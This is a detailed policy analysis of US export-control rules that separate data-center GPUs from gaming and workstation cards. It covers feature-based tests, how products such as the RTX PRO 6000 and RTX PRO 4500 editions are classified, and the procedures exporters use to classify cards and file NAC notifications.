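| GeForce RTX 5090 (gaming) | Plug-in card | Open-air | Yes | No | 32 GB GDDR | No | Yes |
| RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition | Plug-in card | Open-air | Yes | No | 96 GB GDDR, ECC | Yes | No |
| RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q Workstation Edition | Plug-in card | Blower | Yes | No | 96 GB GDDR, ECC | Yes | No |
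| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | Plug-in card | Server airflow | No (disabled) | No | 96 GB GDDR, ECC | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 SXM | Module | From the server | No | Yes | 141 GB HBM, ECC | Yes | No |
| AMD MI325X | Module | From the server | No | Yes | 256 GB HBM, ECC | Yes | No |
| Blackwell chip in a 72-chip rack | Rack system | Liquid, from the rack | No | Yes | About 187 GB HBM, ECC | Yes | No |

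Cooling is the best single indicator. The four server products rely on a server or rack to cool them, and the other four cool themselves. Working display outputs separate the two groups equally well, but they are harder to check because the Server Edition has display sockets that are disabled.

Testing for module form, HBM or fast links classifies seven products correctly but misses the Server Edition, which has none of these features. Testing for error correction or hardware partitions classifies six correctly, because both workstation cards have these features and are wrongly counted as data center products. Using the driver license as the test also classifies six correctly if the absence of a ban counts as a sign of a server product.

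The comparison covers only eight products, seven of them from one company. It also treats the makers' own descriptions as correct, so it shows which features currently match those descriptions. Makers may change these features once a legal result depends on them.

The L4, a data center card, and the RTX 4500 Ada, a workstation card, are a fairer test of these features because both fall within Note 2's TPP limit. Cooling distinguishes them correctly, since the L4 is passively cooled and the RTX 4500 Ada has a fan. HBM and fast links would not identify the L4 as a data center product, because it has neither.

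Cooling alone classifies all eight products correctly, so combining it with other features can't improve accuracy on them, but it can make the test harder to evade. A rule could treat a product as designed for data centers if it has any one of four features: reliance on server cooling, no working display outputs, HBM, or a fast chip-to-chip link. Adding a fan would no longer exempt the L4, which would still lack display outputs, or the H200, which would still have HBM and NVLink.

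This combination is weakest for the Server Edition. Nvidia could free the card from export controls by adding a blower and enabling the display outputs, which would make it very similar to the Max-Q. A test based on features could then hardly treat the two cards differently. If Nvidia still advertised the altered card for servers, only the "marketed" half of the data-center test would cover it.

### Checklists, weighted tests and bright lines

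BIS could combine features in several ways, and each would give makers a different reason to change their products.

A checklist of features can require a product to have all of them or just one. If it required all of them, a maker could escape it by removing whichever feature was cheapest to remove. The Server Edition has no HBM, so it would escape any such checklist that included HBM without being changed. A checklist that required only one feature would be harder to escape, because the maker would have to remove every feature on the list. But it would also wrongly cover more products, such as a fanless factory card that nobody would put in a server.

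A weighted test gives some features more importance than others. As an invented example, suppose a product gets 3 points each for HBM and a fast link, 2 each for server cooling and a lack of working display outputs, and 1 each for error correction and virtualization. It counts as a data-center product if it scores at least 4:

$$\text{Score} = 3H + 3L + 2C + 2D + E + V$$

Each letter is 1 if the product has the feature and 0 if it does not. The GeForce cards score 0, the RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards score 2, the Server Edition scores 6, and the H200 scores 12. A fanless factory card with display outputs and error correction scores 3, so the weighted test does not classify it as a data center product, although the one-feature checklist would.

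The disadvantage is that makers can choose which features to change to lower a card's score. The Server Edition would still score 4 if the company added a fan, but disabling error correction as well would reduce the score to 3. The company could then ship the card with its display outputs still disabled, and a buyer might be able to turn error correction back on. The one-feature checklist would still catch the card because its display outputs don't work.

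BIS could instead weigh all the features without assigning them fixed points, as the FDA does with evidence of intended use. This would prevent makers from designing a product to score just below the limit, but honest exporters would be unable to calculate whether a card is covered and might have to ask BIS about each new one.

A bright line is a fixed limit on something measurable, such as memory bandwidth. It is the easiest test to apply, and two exporters with the same card should get the same result. Makers can also see exactly what to change to stay within the limit. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on a chip's external connections as one of its conditions for controlling advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 server chip whose NVLink connections ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of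 600. BIS dropped the connection limit in October 2023. It later explained that it had found chips outside the 2022 controls that were nearly as capable of training AI models.

A bright line is more useful if makers can avoid it only by giving up something that data-center customers value. A slower link makes a chip worse for training, so a limit on link speed partly achieves its purpose even when a maker designs around it. Changing the cooler doesn't make the chip worse for training. But a performance limit strict enough to catch the L4 would also catch faster gaming and workstation cards, which Note 2 is meant to avoid.

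For cards that plug into a slot, the one-feature checklist seems the best of these methods if exporters can rebut obvious mistakes. For example, the exporter of a fanless factory card could show that the card fits only a particular machine. Allowing rebuttals would bring back some uncertainty, but only for the minority of products that the checklist catches by accident.

### Published proposals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already combined technical features in its guidance for chip factories. In October 2023, BIS told factories to investigate certain orders from companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country if the product would contain both high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors. By January 2025, BIS had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the 3A090 thresholds. It warned that customers could order chips just below the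 transistor limit and have another company package them into a more powerful product.

The presumption that BIS introduced that month therefore used lower limits. Originally, a factory or approved packaging company could overcome it by attesting that the packaged chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Chips from approved designers, including Nvidia and AMD, did not need to meet these limits.

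This method would not work for Note 2. The L4 and the RTX 4500 Ada use the same die design, which has about 36 billion transistors, and neither card has HBM, so any test based on transistor count and HBM would classify them the same way. The RTX 5080 gaming card has more transistors, about 46 billion. The presumption helps a factory that doubts a customer's claims about a chip's performance, and it was not meant to distinguish gaming cards from server cards.

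The January 2026 review policy for China and Macau distinguishes among server products. Besides the TPP limit of 21,000, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set a limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second on total memory bandwidth. The MI325X, with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second, barely qualifies. AMD was already selling it when BIS set the limits, and BIS named it as an example, so in this case the government seems to have chosen the limits to fit the product.

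That policy shows which features the government is willing to check. Applicants must supply figures for TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity inside the package and peak power, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Laboratory tests must confirm most of these figures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*. Neither account mentions coolers or display outputs.

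The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) also proposes using performance figures. Its limit would be based on total processing performance (TPP), performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth, and would be adjusted as Chinese chips improve. The aim is to sell China only chips that are slightly better than its own. The limit would treat a gaming card and a server card with the same figures alike, so it would bypass the data-center test instead of clarifying it.

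The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) suggested leaving more specific technical limits to further discussions with a BIS advisory committee, but its proposed mass-market exclusion does include one design condition. The maker would have to design the product so that users could install it without substantial help. The product would also have to be on general sale from stock at retail. These conditions fit a GeForce card well and rule out an SXM module. But online shops also sell L4 cards, and anyone who can install a gaming card in a desktop can install an L4 in a server. The exclusion could therefore exempt the L4, which the density threshold now catches.

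IAPS was pessimistic about all such attempts. It knew of no technical classification precise enough to stop chip makers from designing around it. It advised BIS to keep the data-center distinction for now while working toward a technical replacement, and it asked chip makers to design consumer cards that differ more clearly from their data-center products.

Chipmakers already have a commercial reason to make gaming cards less useful in large clusters. IAPS estimated that high-end consumer cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center cards and offer about three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. If gaming cards worked equally well in large clusters, fewer companies would pay for server products. Nvidia has at times limited the AI performance of its consumer cards. The incentive may be reversed in China. If gaming cards are the only fast products a US company can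 sell there, making them less useful for AI would reduce its sales.

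## Where professional workstation cards fall

Workstation cards are the hardest class of products to classify under the data-center test. Chip makers can leave features out of gaming cards, but workstation buyers want many of the same features as server operators. An engineering firm, for example, may need error-correcting memory, years of driver support and four fast cards in one machine. These cards are hardly consumer goods, but they aren't clearly server parts either, and computer makers sell some of them in both desktop and rack-mounted machines.

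### "Datacenter or consumer use"

Professional workstation cards, such as one a structural engineer uses to simulate a bridge, have no obvious category in the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance. For NAC notifications, the bureau's December 2023 FAQs mention only "datacenter or consumer use," and the October 2023 rule introduced the NAC license exception under a heading about "consumer-grade" chips.

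The regulation is less restrictive than the guidance. Note 2 and NAC both depend on whether an item is designed or marketed for data centers, and neither requires it to be a consumer product. A workstation card not designed or marketed for data centers can therefore benefit from them even if only businesses buy it. An FAQ cannot add a condition to a regulation, so an exporter can describe the card as a workstation product and explain why it is not for data centers.

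Exporters cannot look up how BIS treated earlier workstation cards. BIS declined to publish a list of chips eligible for NAC because it also considers the end user, the end use and the volume. The closest thing to an official answer is the January 2026 chip tariff, which lists workstations alongside gaming and cars as "non-data center" consumer applications. The tariff does not govern export licenses, but it suggests that officials group workstations with consumer products when the only other category is data centers.

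### Cards with a TPP below 4,800

Nvidia's RTX 5000 Ada shows how much can depend on the test below this limit. Its data sheet gives a speed of 1,044 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. The dense figure is half of that, so:

$$\text{TPP} = \frac{1{,}044}{2} \times 8 \approx 4{,}180$$

The die has an area of about 609 square millimeters, which gives a performance density of about 6.9. Nvidia uses the same die design in the faster RTX 6000 Ada and disables part of it for this card. BIS tells exporters in its FAQs to count the whole area of a logic die, so the disabled part presumably counts too.

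3A090 applies to the RTX 5000 Ada only if the card is designed or marketed for data centers. In that case, it falls under 3A090.a, needs a license for China and cannot use License Exception NAC. TweakTown's *US government might not like NVIDIA's new RTX 5880 Ada workstation GPU* reported that the updated rules did not ban the card. Because the card's performance density is above 5.92, that report can be right only if the card is not designed or marketed for data centers.

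The RTX 5880 Ada is better evidence of what Nvidia thought. According to Kowatek's *Compliant with Sanctions, Available Globally*, Nvidia designed this workstation card to comply with the latest US rules so that it could ship to China without restrictions. It uses the same die design as the RTX 6000 Ada, but with 14,080 processing cores enabled instead of 18,176. Its TPP is about 4,430 and its density about 7.3.

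A data-center card with its TPP cut to 4,430 would still fall under 3A090.a. With a die of this size, it would need a TPP below about 1,950 to avoid 3A090 altogether. The cut makes sense only if Nvidia was relying on Note 2, and so considered the card neither designed nor marketed for data centers.

However, Wccftech's *US Adds Even More NVIDIA GPUs To China Ban List* named the RTX A6000, an older workstation card, among the products that the October 2023 rule restricted. With a TPP of about 2,480 and a density of about 3.9, that card falls under 3A090 only if it is designed or marketed for data centers, in which case 3A090.b covers it. If the report was right, somebody had classified a workstation card as a data-center product. The evidence is weak, though, because Wccftech was relaying another website's list and Nvidia sold a server card, the A40, with the same die design.

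### Cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more

The RTX 6000 Ada performs 1,457 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity and has a TPP of about 5,830, so the data-center test affects only its eligibility for License Exceptions NAC and ACA.

When Nvidia described the effects of the October 2023 rule, it named six server products and the GeForce RTX 4090 but no workstation card, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips, Products* (2023). The omission does not show that Nvidia considered the RTX 6000 Ada exempt, because the company gave the names as examples of chips above the thresholds. The RTX 6000 Ada is also faster than the RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,290.

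The table gives the results for exports to China. The TPP figures use dense performance, and the densities use published die areas.

| Workstation card | TPP | Density | If for data centers | If not for data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 2,480 | 3.9 | .b, NAC available | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX 4500 Ada | 2,540 | 8.6 | .a, no NAC | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell | 3,230 | 8.6 | .a, no NAC | Outside 3A090 |
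| RTX 5000 Ada | 4,180 | 6.9 | .a, no NAC | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell, 72 GB | 4,280 | 5.7 | .b, NAC available | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX 5880 Ada | 4,430 | 7.3 | .a, no NAC | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX 6000 Ada | 5,830 | 9.6 | .a, no NAC | .a, NAC available |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Max-Q | 7,020 | 9.4 | .a, no NAC | .a, NAC available |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation | 8,000 | 10.7 | .a, no NAC | .a, NAC available |

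Nvidia makes the RTX PRO 5000 from a very large die with many units disabled, so its performance density stays below 5.92. The card would therefore remain eligible for License Exception NAC even if it were found to be designed or marketed for data centers. The same finding about the slower RTX PRO 4500 would make that card ineligible.

### The RTX PRO 6000 editions

All three RTX PRO 6000 cards have 24,064 processing cores, but Nvidia advertises them to different buyers.

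In the Server Edition's data sheet, NVIDIA describes the card as a data center platform "optimized for 24/7 enterprise data center operations" and says it will sell it through cloud and data center partners. When the product family launched, HotHardware's *NVIDIA Blackwell RTX Pro To Supercharge AI Workstations, Servers And Laptops* called the Server Edition the family's only data center product.

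NVIDIA promotes the Workstation Edition as the most powerful desktop GPU ever made and recommends it for machines with a single card. PNY's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition* data sheet is aimed at AI developers and researchers as well as designers, and mentions work on large language models. None of that refers to a data center, and a developer can do such work at a desk. The card's size and cooler also suggest desktop use. It should therefore count as neither designed nor marketed for data centers, so NAC should remain available.

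The Max-Q is harder to classify. NVIDIA calls its design "density-optimized" and invites buyers to scale from one card to four. The company's comparison of the three editions ties this claim to "dense workstation configurations," although server operators care about density too. The same comparison uses the slogan "from desktop to data center," but the slogan covers the whole family, so it is weak evidence of where any one card falls in that range.

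Nvidia's own advertising therefore favors treating the Max-Q as a workstation card, but Lenovo also markets it for servers. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Max-Q Workstation Edition GPU* offers the card as an option for two rack servers, with up to three cards in each, and describes it as part of an Nvidia server platform. Lenovo also sells the Max-Q in a desktop computer, the ThinkStation P4, according to Digital Citizen's *Lenovo ThinkStation P4 brings Ryzen PRO 9000 and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell*.

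If each exporter is responsible for its own marketing, Lenovo can treat the Max-Q in a ThinkStation as a workstation product. But it markets the rack option for data centers, so NAC should be unavailable for that option. Nvidia's position depends on how much it supports the rack sales. If it tests the card in Lenovo's servers or supplies cards for them, those shipments look like data-center sales too.

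The Lenovo guide also weakens one of the better physical signs of a server card, disabled display outputs. Lenovo ships the Max-Q option with its outputs turned off, as Nvidia does with the Server Edition. Customers can turn on the Max-Q's outputs with an Nvidia software tool, and Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition PCIe Gen5 GPU* refers buyers of the Server Edition to the same tool.

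### The RTX PRO 4500: two editions below the limit

The RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell also comes in workstation and server editions. Both have a total processing performance below 4,800, so a mistake about what either edition is designed or marketed for could lead to the wrong conclusion about whether 3A090 applies.

Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell Workstation Edition PCIe GPU* (2026) gives a speed of 1,617 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity. Halving that to get the dense speed, then multiplying by 4 bits, gives a TPP of about 3,230. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell Server Edition PCIe Gen5 GPU* lists the same number of cores and almost the same speed but does not mention sparsity. An exporter who assumed that speed was dense would calculate a TPP of about 6,490 and wrongly conclude that Note 2 could not apply to this chip.

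The two cards have the same 32 gigabytes of memory. The differences are these:

| | Workstation Edition | Server Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Fan | Server airflow |
| Width | Two slots | One slot |
| Display outputs | Four, off by default at Lenovo | None |
| Hardware partitions | No | Up to two |
| vGPU software | No | Yes |
| Maximum power | 200 watts | 165 watts |

Nvidia has separated the RTX PRO 4500 editions more clearly than those in the RTX PRO 6000 family. The Server Edition has no display sockets, and the Workstation Edition cannot divide its chip among users. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell Server Edition Packs Over 10K Cores* that customers can order the Server Edition from system builders and cloud providers. On features alone, the Server Edition falls under 3A090.a and the Workstation Edition falls outside 3A090.

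Lenovo marks both as "Controlled," which it says means the US government does not allow their sale in certain markets. One possible reason is that Lenovo offers the Workstation Edition for rack servers. In the card's guide, Lenovo also recommends it for "at-scale deployments" and virtual desktops, in a paragraph that also appears in the Server Edition's guide. Lenovo probably copied the text, since the workstation card does not support Nvidia's virtualization software. Carelessly copied text would still be marketing if it reached people choosing cards for a data center.

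That explanation does not fit the previous generation. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem and ThinkAgile GPU Summary* also lists the RTX 4500 Ada as an option for rack servers, but as uncontrolled and available in all markets. Both cards have a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 and a density of about 8.6, so if rack sales put the newer card in 3A090, they should put the older one there too. Lenovo's guides give no reason for the difference, but the company may have become more cautious, or it may be following a classification from Nvidia or a restriction outside 3A090.

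### What published ECCNs reveal

Nvidia publishes its ECCNs through a search tool that takes part numbers. The workstation and server editions have different part numbers, so Nvidia can classify them separately. The tool is also meant to show any formal classification by BIS. But Nvidia provides the information "AS IS," reserves the right to change it and leaves the user responsible for complying with the law. PNY, which sells Nvidia's professional cards, lists ECCN information among its services for government customers. Lenovo's "Controlled" label doesn't include an ECCN or a reason, so it can't replace this information.

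An ECCN is most informative for a card with a TPP below 4,800. If Nvidia classified the RTX PRO 4500 Workstation Edition under 4A090, the entry for cards and computers that contain 3A090 chips, it would be treating the card's chip as a data-center chip. If it classified the card outside 4A090 and the ".z" paragraphs, it would be relying on Note 2. All three editions of the RTX PRO 6000 exceed 4,800, so they can have the same ECCN even if Nvidia considers only one of them a data-center product.

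### AMD, Intel and desk-side computers

AMD's Radeon AI PRO R9700 is in the same position as the RTX PRO 4500. AMD lists its dense speed as 383 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 3,060 and a density of about 8.6. AMD sells the card for AI work on desktop computers, so Note 2 should exclude it. But an AMD partner that offered it in rack servers would face the same problem as Lenovo.

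Intel's Arc Pro B60 performs 197 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 1,580. That is just below the lowest threshold of 1,600, so it does not matter whether the chip is designed or marketed for data centers. Some manufacturers put two of these chips on one card, but that does not bring the card into 4A090, because the entry covers only items with at least one chip that meets the 3A090 limits by itself.

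Desk-side AI computers fit the categories even less neatly. Nvidia rates its small DGX Spark at one petaflop for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, or a TPP of about 2,000. If the combined area of its logic dies is 625 square millimeters or less, whether 3A090 covers its chip depends on the data-center test. Nvidia designed the machine for a developer's desk, and even two linked together fall far short of a data center, so Note 2 should normally apply.

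Nvidia sells the larger DGX Station for use beside a desk but builds it around a desktop version of a chip from its rack systems. The chip's TPP is far above 4,800, so the machine needs a license or an exception whether or not it counts as designed or marketed for data centers. To use the NAC exception, Nvidia could argue that the "item" is the complete computer, which nobody would install in a data center. BIS could reply that Nvidia designed the chip inside it for data centers.

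Nvidia reports these products separately from its data center business. It listed the DGX Spark and the 72-gigabyte RTX PRO 5000 under "Professional Visualization" for the quarter that ended in January 2026, and the DGX Station for Windows under "Edge Computing" in August. But the RTX PRO 4500 Server Edition appears among the data center announcements in an earlier 2026 report. These reports are weak evidence of marketing because they are written for investors rather than buyers, but they show how Nvidia classifies its own products.

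### Would the ENERGY STAR definition help?

BIS could give workstations a category of their own, and another US agency already has a definition. ENERGY STAR is the Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary label for energy-efficient products. Its computer specification describes a workstation as a high-performance, single-user computer for work such as graphics, design and software development. To qualify:

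- the maker must market the computer as a workstation;
- its mean time between failures must be at least 15,000 hours;
- it must support error-correcting or buffered memory;
- it must have several further features from a list, such as extra power for high-end graphics.

A maker cannot meet this definition just by labeling a product a workstation. But the technical conditions separate workstations from ordinary desktops, while Note 2 depends on separating them from servers. Servers also have error-correcting memory, and 15,000 hours is less than two years of continuous operation. If BIS adapted the conditions for graphics cards, all three RTX PRO 6000 editions and both RTX PRO 4500 editions would meet the memory requirement. Only the marketing condition would then distinguish the editions, and marketing is already half of the data-center test.

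The words "single-user" offer a more promising test. According to Lenovo's guides, both Server Editions support sharing through Nvidia's vGPU software, while the Max-Q and the RTX PRO 4500 Workstation Edition do not. But the older RTX 6000 Ada also supports it, so this test would classify a card that Nvidia sold for workstations as a server card.

The definition would work better if BIS applied it to the computer that receives the card. Lenovo's ThinkStation could qualify as a workstation but its rack servers could not, so the same Max-Q would be treated differently in each. That matches how Lenovo sells it. If a card ships alone, though, there is no computer to examine, and the exporter would have to rely on the buyer's account of where it will go.

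### Whether to treat the whole class as data-center chips

The Max-Q workstation card has about 88 percent of the Server Edition's TPP but uses 300 watts, while the Server Edition can use 600. At those power levels, the Max-Q provides about 23 units of TPP per watt and the Server Edition about 13. Operators can narrow the gap by lowering the Server Edition's power limit, but a data center short of electricity might still prefer the Max-Q.

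Sellers also treat the two kinds of card as substitutes. When Lenovo withdrew the RTX 6000 Ada as a server option in March 2026, Lenovo Press directed buyers who wanted a newer card to the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition. Stricter treatment would have a modest commercial cost for Nvidia. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Professional Visualization brought in $1.3 billion of the company's $68.1 billion in revenue (NVIDIA, 2026). Losing every sale in that market worldwide would reduce Nvidia's revenue by about 2 percent.

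One argument against treating every workstation card as a data-center product is that some gaming cards are faster. The RTX 5080, a gaming card with a TPP of about 3,600, uses the same die design as the RTX PRO 4500 workstation card and outperforms it. If BIS treated all workstation cards as data-center products, an architect's office in Shanghai could buy the RTX 5080 without a license under 3A090 but would need one for the slower RTX PRO 4500. The professional card has more memory, which matters for AI, but Note 2 does not mention memory.

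The text also favors a narrower approach. Note 2 depends on whether a card is designed or marketed for data centers, and a card can be professional, expensive and good at AI without being either. If a company makes a separate server edition with different cooling and its own sales channels, that is some evidence that it designed the workstation edition for something else. The performance argument is a good reason for BIS to reconsider the rule, but as an interpretation of the current wording it has the same flaw as the capability reading, because it would also cover gaming cards.

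Under the current rule, it is better to judge each edition and how each exporter sells it. The RTX PRO 4500 Workstation Edition should be outside 3A090 when a company sells it for desktop computers. When a company offers the same card as an option for rack servers in data centers, Note 2 should not exclude it, even though it is labeled "Workstation Edition."

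## How exporters and enforcers can verify a classification

The EAR let exporters classify their own products, so companies that sell graphics cards usually decide for themselves whether a card is designed or marketed for data centers. BIS may never review the classification unless the exporter asks it a question, files a notification or comes under investigation. A company that sells the RTX PRO 4500 Workstation Edition in both desktop computers and rack servers has to classify each product and be able to defend its decision years later.

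### Classifying a card

Suppose a reseller in California wants to ship 200 workstation cards to an engineering firm in Shanghai. It should start from the part number, because one model name can cover several editions. It can then look up the manufacturer's ECCN for that part or ask the manufacturer for it. The manufacturer's classification is useful but not final, because the reseller may have advertised the card to different customers.

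The next step is to check the chip's performance figures, because they determine whether and how the data-center test applies. A chip below all the 3A090 thresholds doesn't need the test. For a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, the test affects only eligibility for License Exceptions NAC and ACA.

Exporters and enforcers can usually calculate TPP from the data sheet. Density is harder to calculate because it depends on die area, which many data sheets omit. Published areas may also include silicon that the rule ignores. In its December 2023 FAQs, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to count memory circuits on a logic die but not separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If one logic die sits on top of another, both areas count. If a package combines several small dies, called chiplets, only the logic chiplets with non-planar transistors count.

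A mistake about area can change the result. Take an invented server chip with a TPP of 2,500, two non-planar chiplets of 200 square millimeters each, and a planar chiplet of 150 square millimeters. The correct density leaves out the planar chiplet:

$$\frac{2{,}500}{400} = 6.25 \qquad \text{and not} \qquad \frac{2{,}500}{550} \approx 4.5$$

If the chip's performance density is 6.25, it is in 3A090.a, and the exporter cannot use License Exception NAC. If the density is 4.5, the chip would seem to be in 3A090.b, with NAC available.

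The reseller then collects evidence on design and marketing. It needs the manufacturer's data sheet, product page and details of the cooler and display outputs, along with its own catalog, website and sales slides. It should also save evidence against its classification, such as a partner's rack-server listing, and record why that evidence did not change the result. Each copy needs a date because web pages change.

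Part 762 of the EAR requires exporters to keep records of their transactions for five years. A short memo with the card's part number, the performance calculation, the evidence and the name of the person who classified the card would let someone else check the reasoning later. The exporter should review the memo when the rules change, a new advertisement appears or the manufacturer raises the card's rated speed.

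### Asking BIS

An exporter who is still unsure can request a classification or an advisory opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) under Part 748 of the EAR, *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*.

In a commodity classification request, the exporter describes a product and BIS replies with the product's ECCN. The exporter files the request through SNAP-R, BIS's online application system, and can include up to six items. The EAR set a target of 14 days for BIS to answer.

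BIS's answer, like a manufacturer's published ECCN, usually resolves the data-center test only for a card with a TPP below 4,800. An exporter of a faster card, such as the RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q, could not use it to determine whether NAC is available.

A classification also covers only the product the exporter described. A company that left a brochure marketing the card for rack servers out of its request, or printed one afterwards, could not safely rely on the reply. The ECCN does not determine whether a particular buyer may receive the card.

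An advisory opinion explains how a regulation applies to a set of facts. In the FAQs, BIS encouraged a commenter to request one on whether a research factory's work counts as "development" or "production." A card maker could ask whether an independent reseller's advertisement affects its own shipments, or a computer maker could ask whether the "item" for NAC is the whole machine. BIS aims to answer within 30 days. An opinion can address the meaning of the phrase more directly than an ECCN can, but it does not authorize a shipment.

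A reseller without the manufacturer's data can sometimes apply Note 2 without knowing a chip's exact density. The largest die a factory can normally print in one piece is about 860 square millimeters, so a single-die chip with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of at least 2.8, well above the 1.6 that 3A090.b requires. For modern single-die chips with a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800, the exact area determines only whether a data-center chip belongs in .a or .b. If the chip is not for data centers, Note 2 excludes it in either case.

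A NAC notification must state the density, and the reseller can authorize BIS to contact the chip's designer for it. BIS expects this to be unnecessary in most cases because it will probably already have the figure. The reseller can't reconstruct the designer's plans, though. If the design evidence is unclear and the manufacturer won't help, submitting a classification request is safer than guessing.

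### The NAC notification

An exporter must notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at least 25 calendar days before sending a card with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China without a license. To use this exception, the exporter opens an export license application in SNAP-R and enters "NAC" as its special purpose, according to the BIS *License exceptions* page.

The notification must include the performance figures and the data sheet or other document on design and marketing. It must also identify the exporter, the other parties and the model, and give the quantity, value and expected end use.

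BIS has 25 days from registration to tell the exporter that it needs a license. If the exporter hears nothing, BIS's tracking system, STELA, shows either a confirmation number or a notice to apply for a license on the 25th day, so the exporter cannot treat silence from BIS as permission. The 25-day period pauses during a lapse in government funding, a catastrophic event or a system failure of several days.

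One notification can cover several shipments of the same items to the same end user, as long as the totals stay within the stated quantity and value. Each shipment needs a written purchase order, except for commercial samples.

NAC is awkward for the consumer products it was meant to help because a notification can name only one ultimate consignee and one end user, and a distributor cannot be a party. Those limits work for a shipment of 200 cards to one engineering firm, but not for a manufacturer that supplies Chinese shops through a distributor and does not know who will buy each card.

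Meeting the technical conditions doesn't guarantee approval, because BIS also reviews notifications for national security concerns. For the same reason, it publishes no list of eligible chips. A refusal is poor evidence that BIS considers a card a data-center product, since BIS may have accepted the exporter's account of the card but objected to the customer. A confirmation is better evidence that BIS does not consider the card a data-center product, because items in 3A090.a are eligible only if they are not designed or marketed for data centers.

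The Semiconductor Industry Association argued in January 2024 that License Exception NAC was in practice a new license requirement. It asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to review each product and end user once and then accept annual reports. It also wanted a way to appeal when BIS demanded a license, and guidance on what quantity to enter when a customer orders a few samples before a large purchase. BIS addressed the quantity problem in April 2024 with a rule that lets exporters estimate future sales. But § 740.8 still requires notice before export and contains no appeal procedure of its own.

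| Procedure | What BIS decides | What it settles about data-center use |
|---|---|---|
| Classification request | The item's ECCN | Settles it for a chip that meets a density threshold and has a TPP from 1,600 to below 4,800; usually not at 4,800 or more |
| Advisory opinion | How a rule applies to stated facts | Can settle a question of interpretation |
| NAC notification | Whether this exporter may use NAC for this customer | A confirmation settles it for a 3A090.a item in that transaction; a refusal may have another cause |

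### One code for two outcomes

The industry association also complained that the control list did not separate products eligible for NAC from products that need a license. A gaming computer and an AI server could both have an ECCN ending in ".z," which means only that the product contains an advanced chip. The association asked BIS to create separate subcategories for products with 3A090.a chips and products with 3A090.b chips.

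The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since done roughly that. Entry 5A992 covers products with certain encryption functions, which many computers have. In *Classification Details*, an unofficial online copy of part of the control list, paragraph 5A992.z has two branches. Z.1 covers products that meet the parameters of 3A090.a or 4A090.a, and z.2 covers those that meet the parameters of 3A090.b or 4A090.b. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) refers to an item as "5A002.z.1.a," so BIS has evidently divided other entries too.

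This solves the problem only for z.2, where the data-center test does not exclude any product from NAC. Branch z.1 still contains both products that the test excludes and products that it does not, because 3A090.a includes gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. If a desktop computer with an RTX 5090 and a server with eight H200 modules both fall under 5A992.z, both belong in z.1, although the desktop may qualify for NAC and the server does not.

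The association partly caused this by asking for the wrong division. It treated .b as the NAC category and .a as the license category, which is not how § 740.8 works. To fix this, BIS would have to divide .a again, with one code for data-center products and another for the rest. Exporters would then have to state in the ECCN whether a product meets the data-center test, where customs officers and buyers could see it.

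### What a customs officer can see

An officer can compare the goods in a shipment leaving the United States with the commercial invoice and the electronic export filing. Exporters submit the filing through the Automated Export System (AES), a government database. They normally do not have to file for shipments worth $2,500 or less, but they must file for ".z" products regardless of value or destination.

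Under the December 2023 FAQs, the exporter of a 3A001.z item enters only "3A001" as the ECCN in the export filing and puts ".z" at the start of the product description. An officer can tell from this that the product contains an advanced chip. The invoice should also show whether the chip falls under .a or .b, which the filing does not.

The license code is a third clue. The customs notice *New BIS License Types C67 (NAC) (Notification required) and C68 (NAC)*, from the Cargo Systems Messaging Service, announced separate codes for shipments that did and did not need a notification. When BIS split the exception in 2024, *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)* moved C68 to ACA, while C67 remained the code for NAC. The exporter also enters the confirmation number from BIS.

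A product exported under code C67 may still be for data centers, because data-center chips in 3A090.b can also use NAC. The officer has to read the code together with the paragraph and, sometimes, the TPP. For exports to China, the combinations mean the following.

| What the papers show | What the exporter is claiming |
|---|---|
| A .b chip, with NAC or a license | For data centers |
| An .a chip with a TPP below 4,800 | For data centers |
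| An .a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, with NAC | Not for data centers |
| An .a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, with a license | Nothing either way |
| No 3A090, 4A090 or ".z" entry, although the chip meets a density threshold and its TPP is below 4,800 | Not for data centers |
| No such entry, although the TPP is 4,800 or more | The entry is wrong on either answer |

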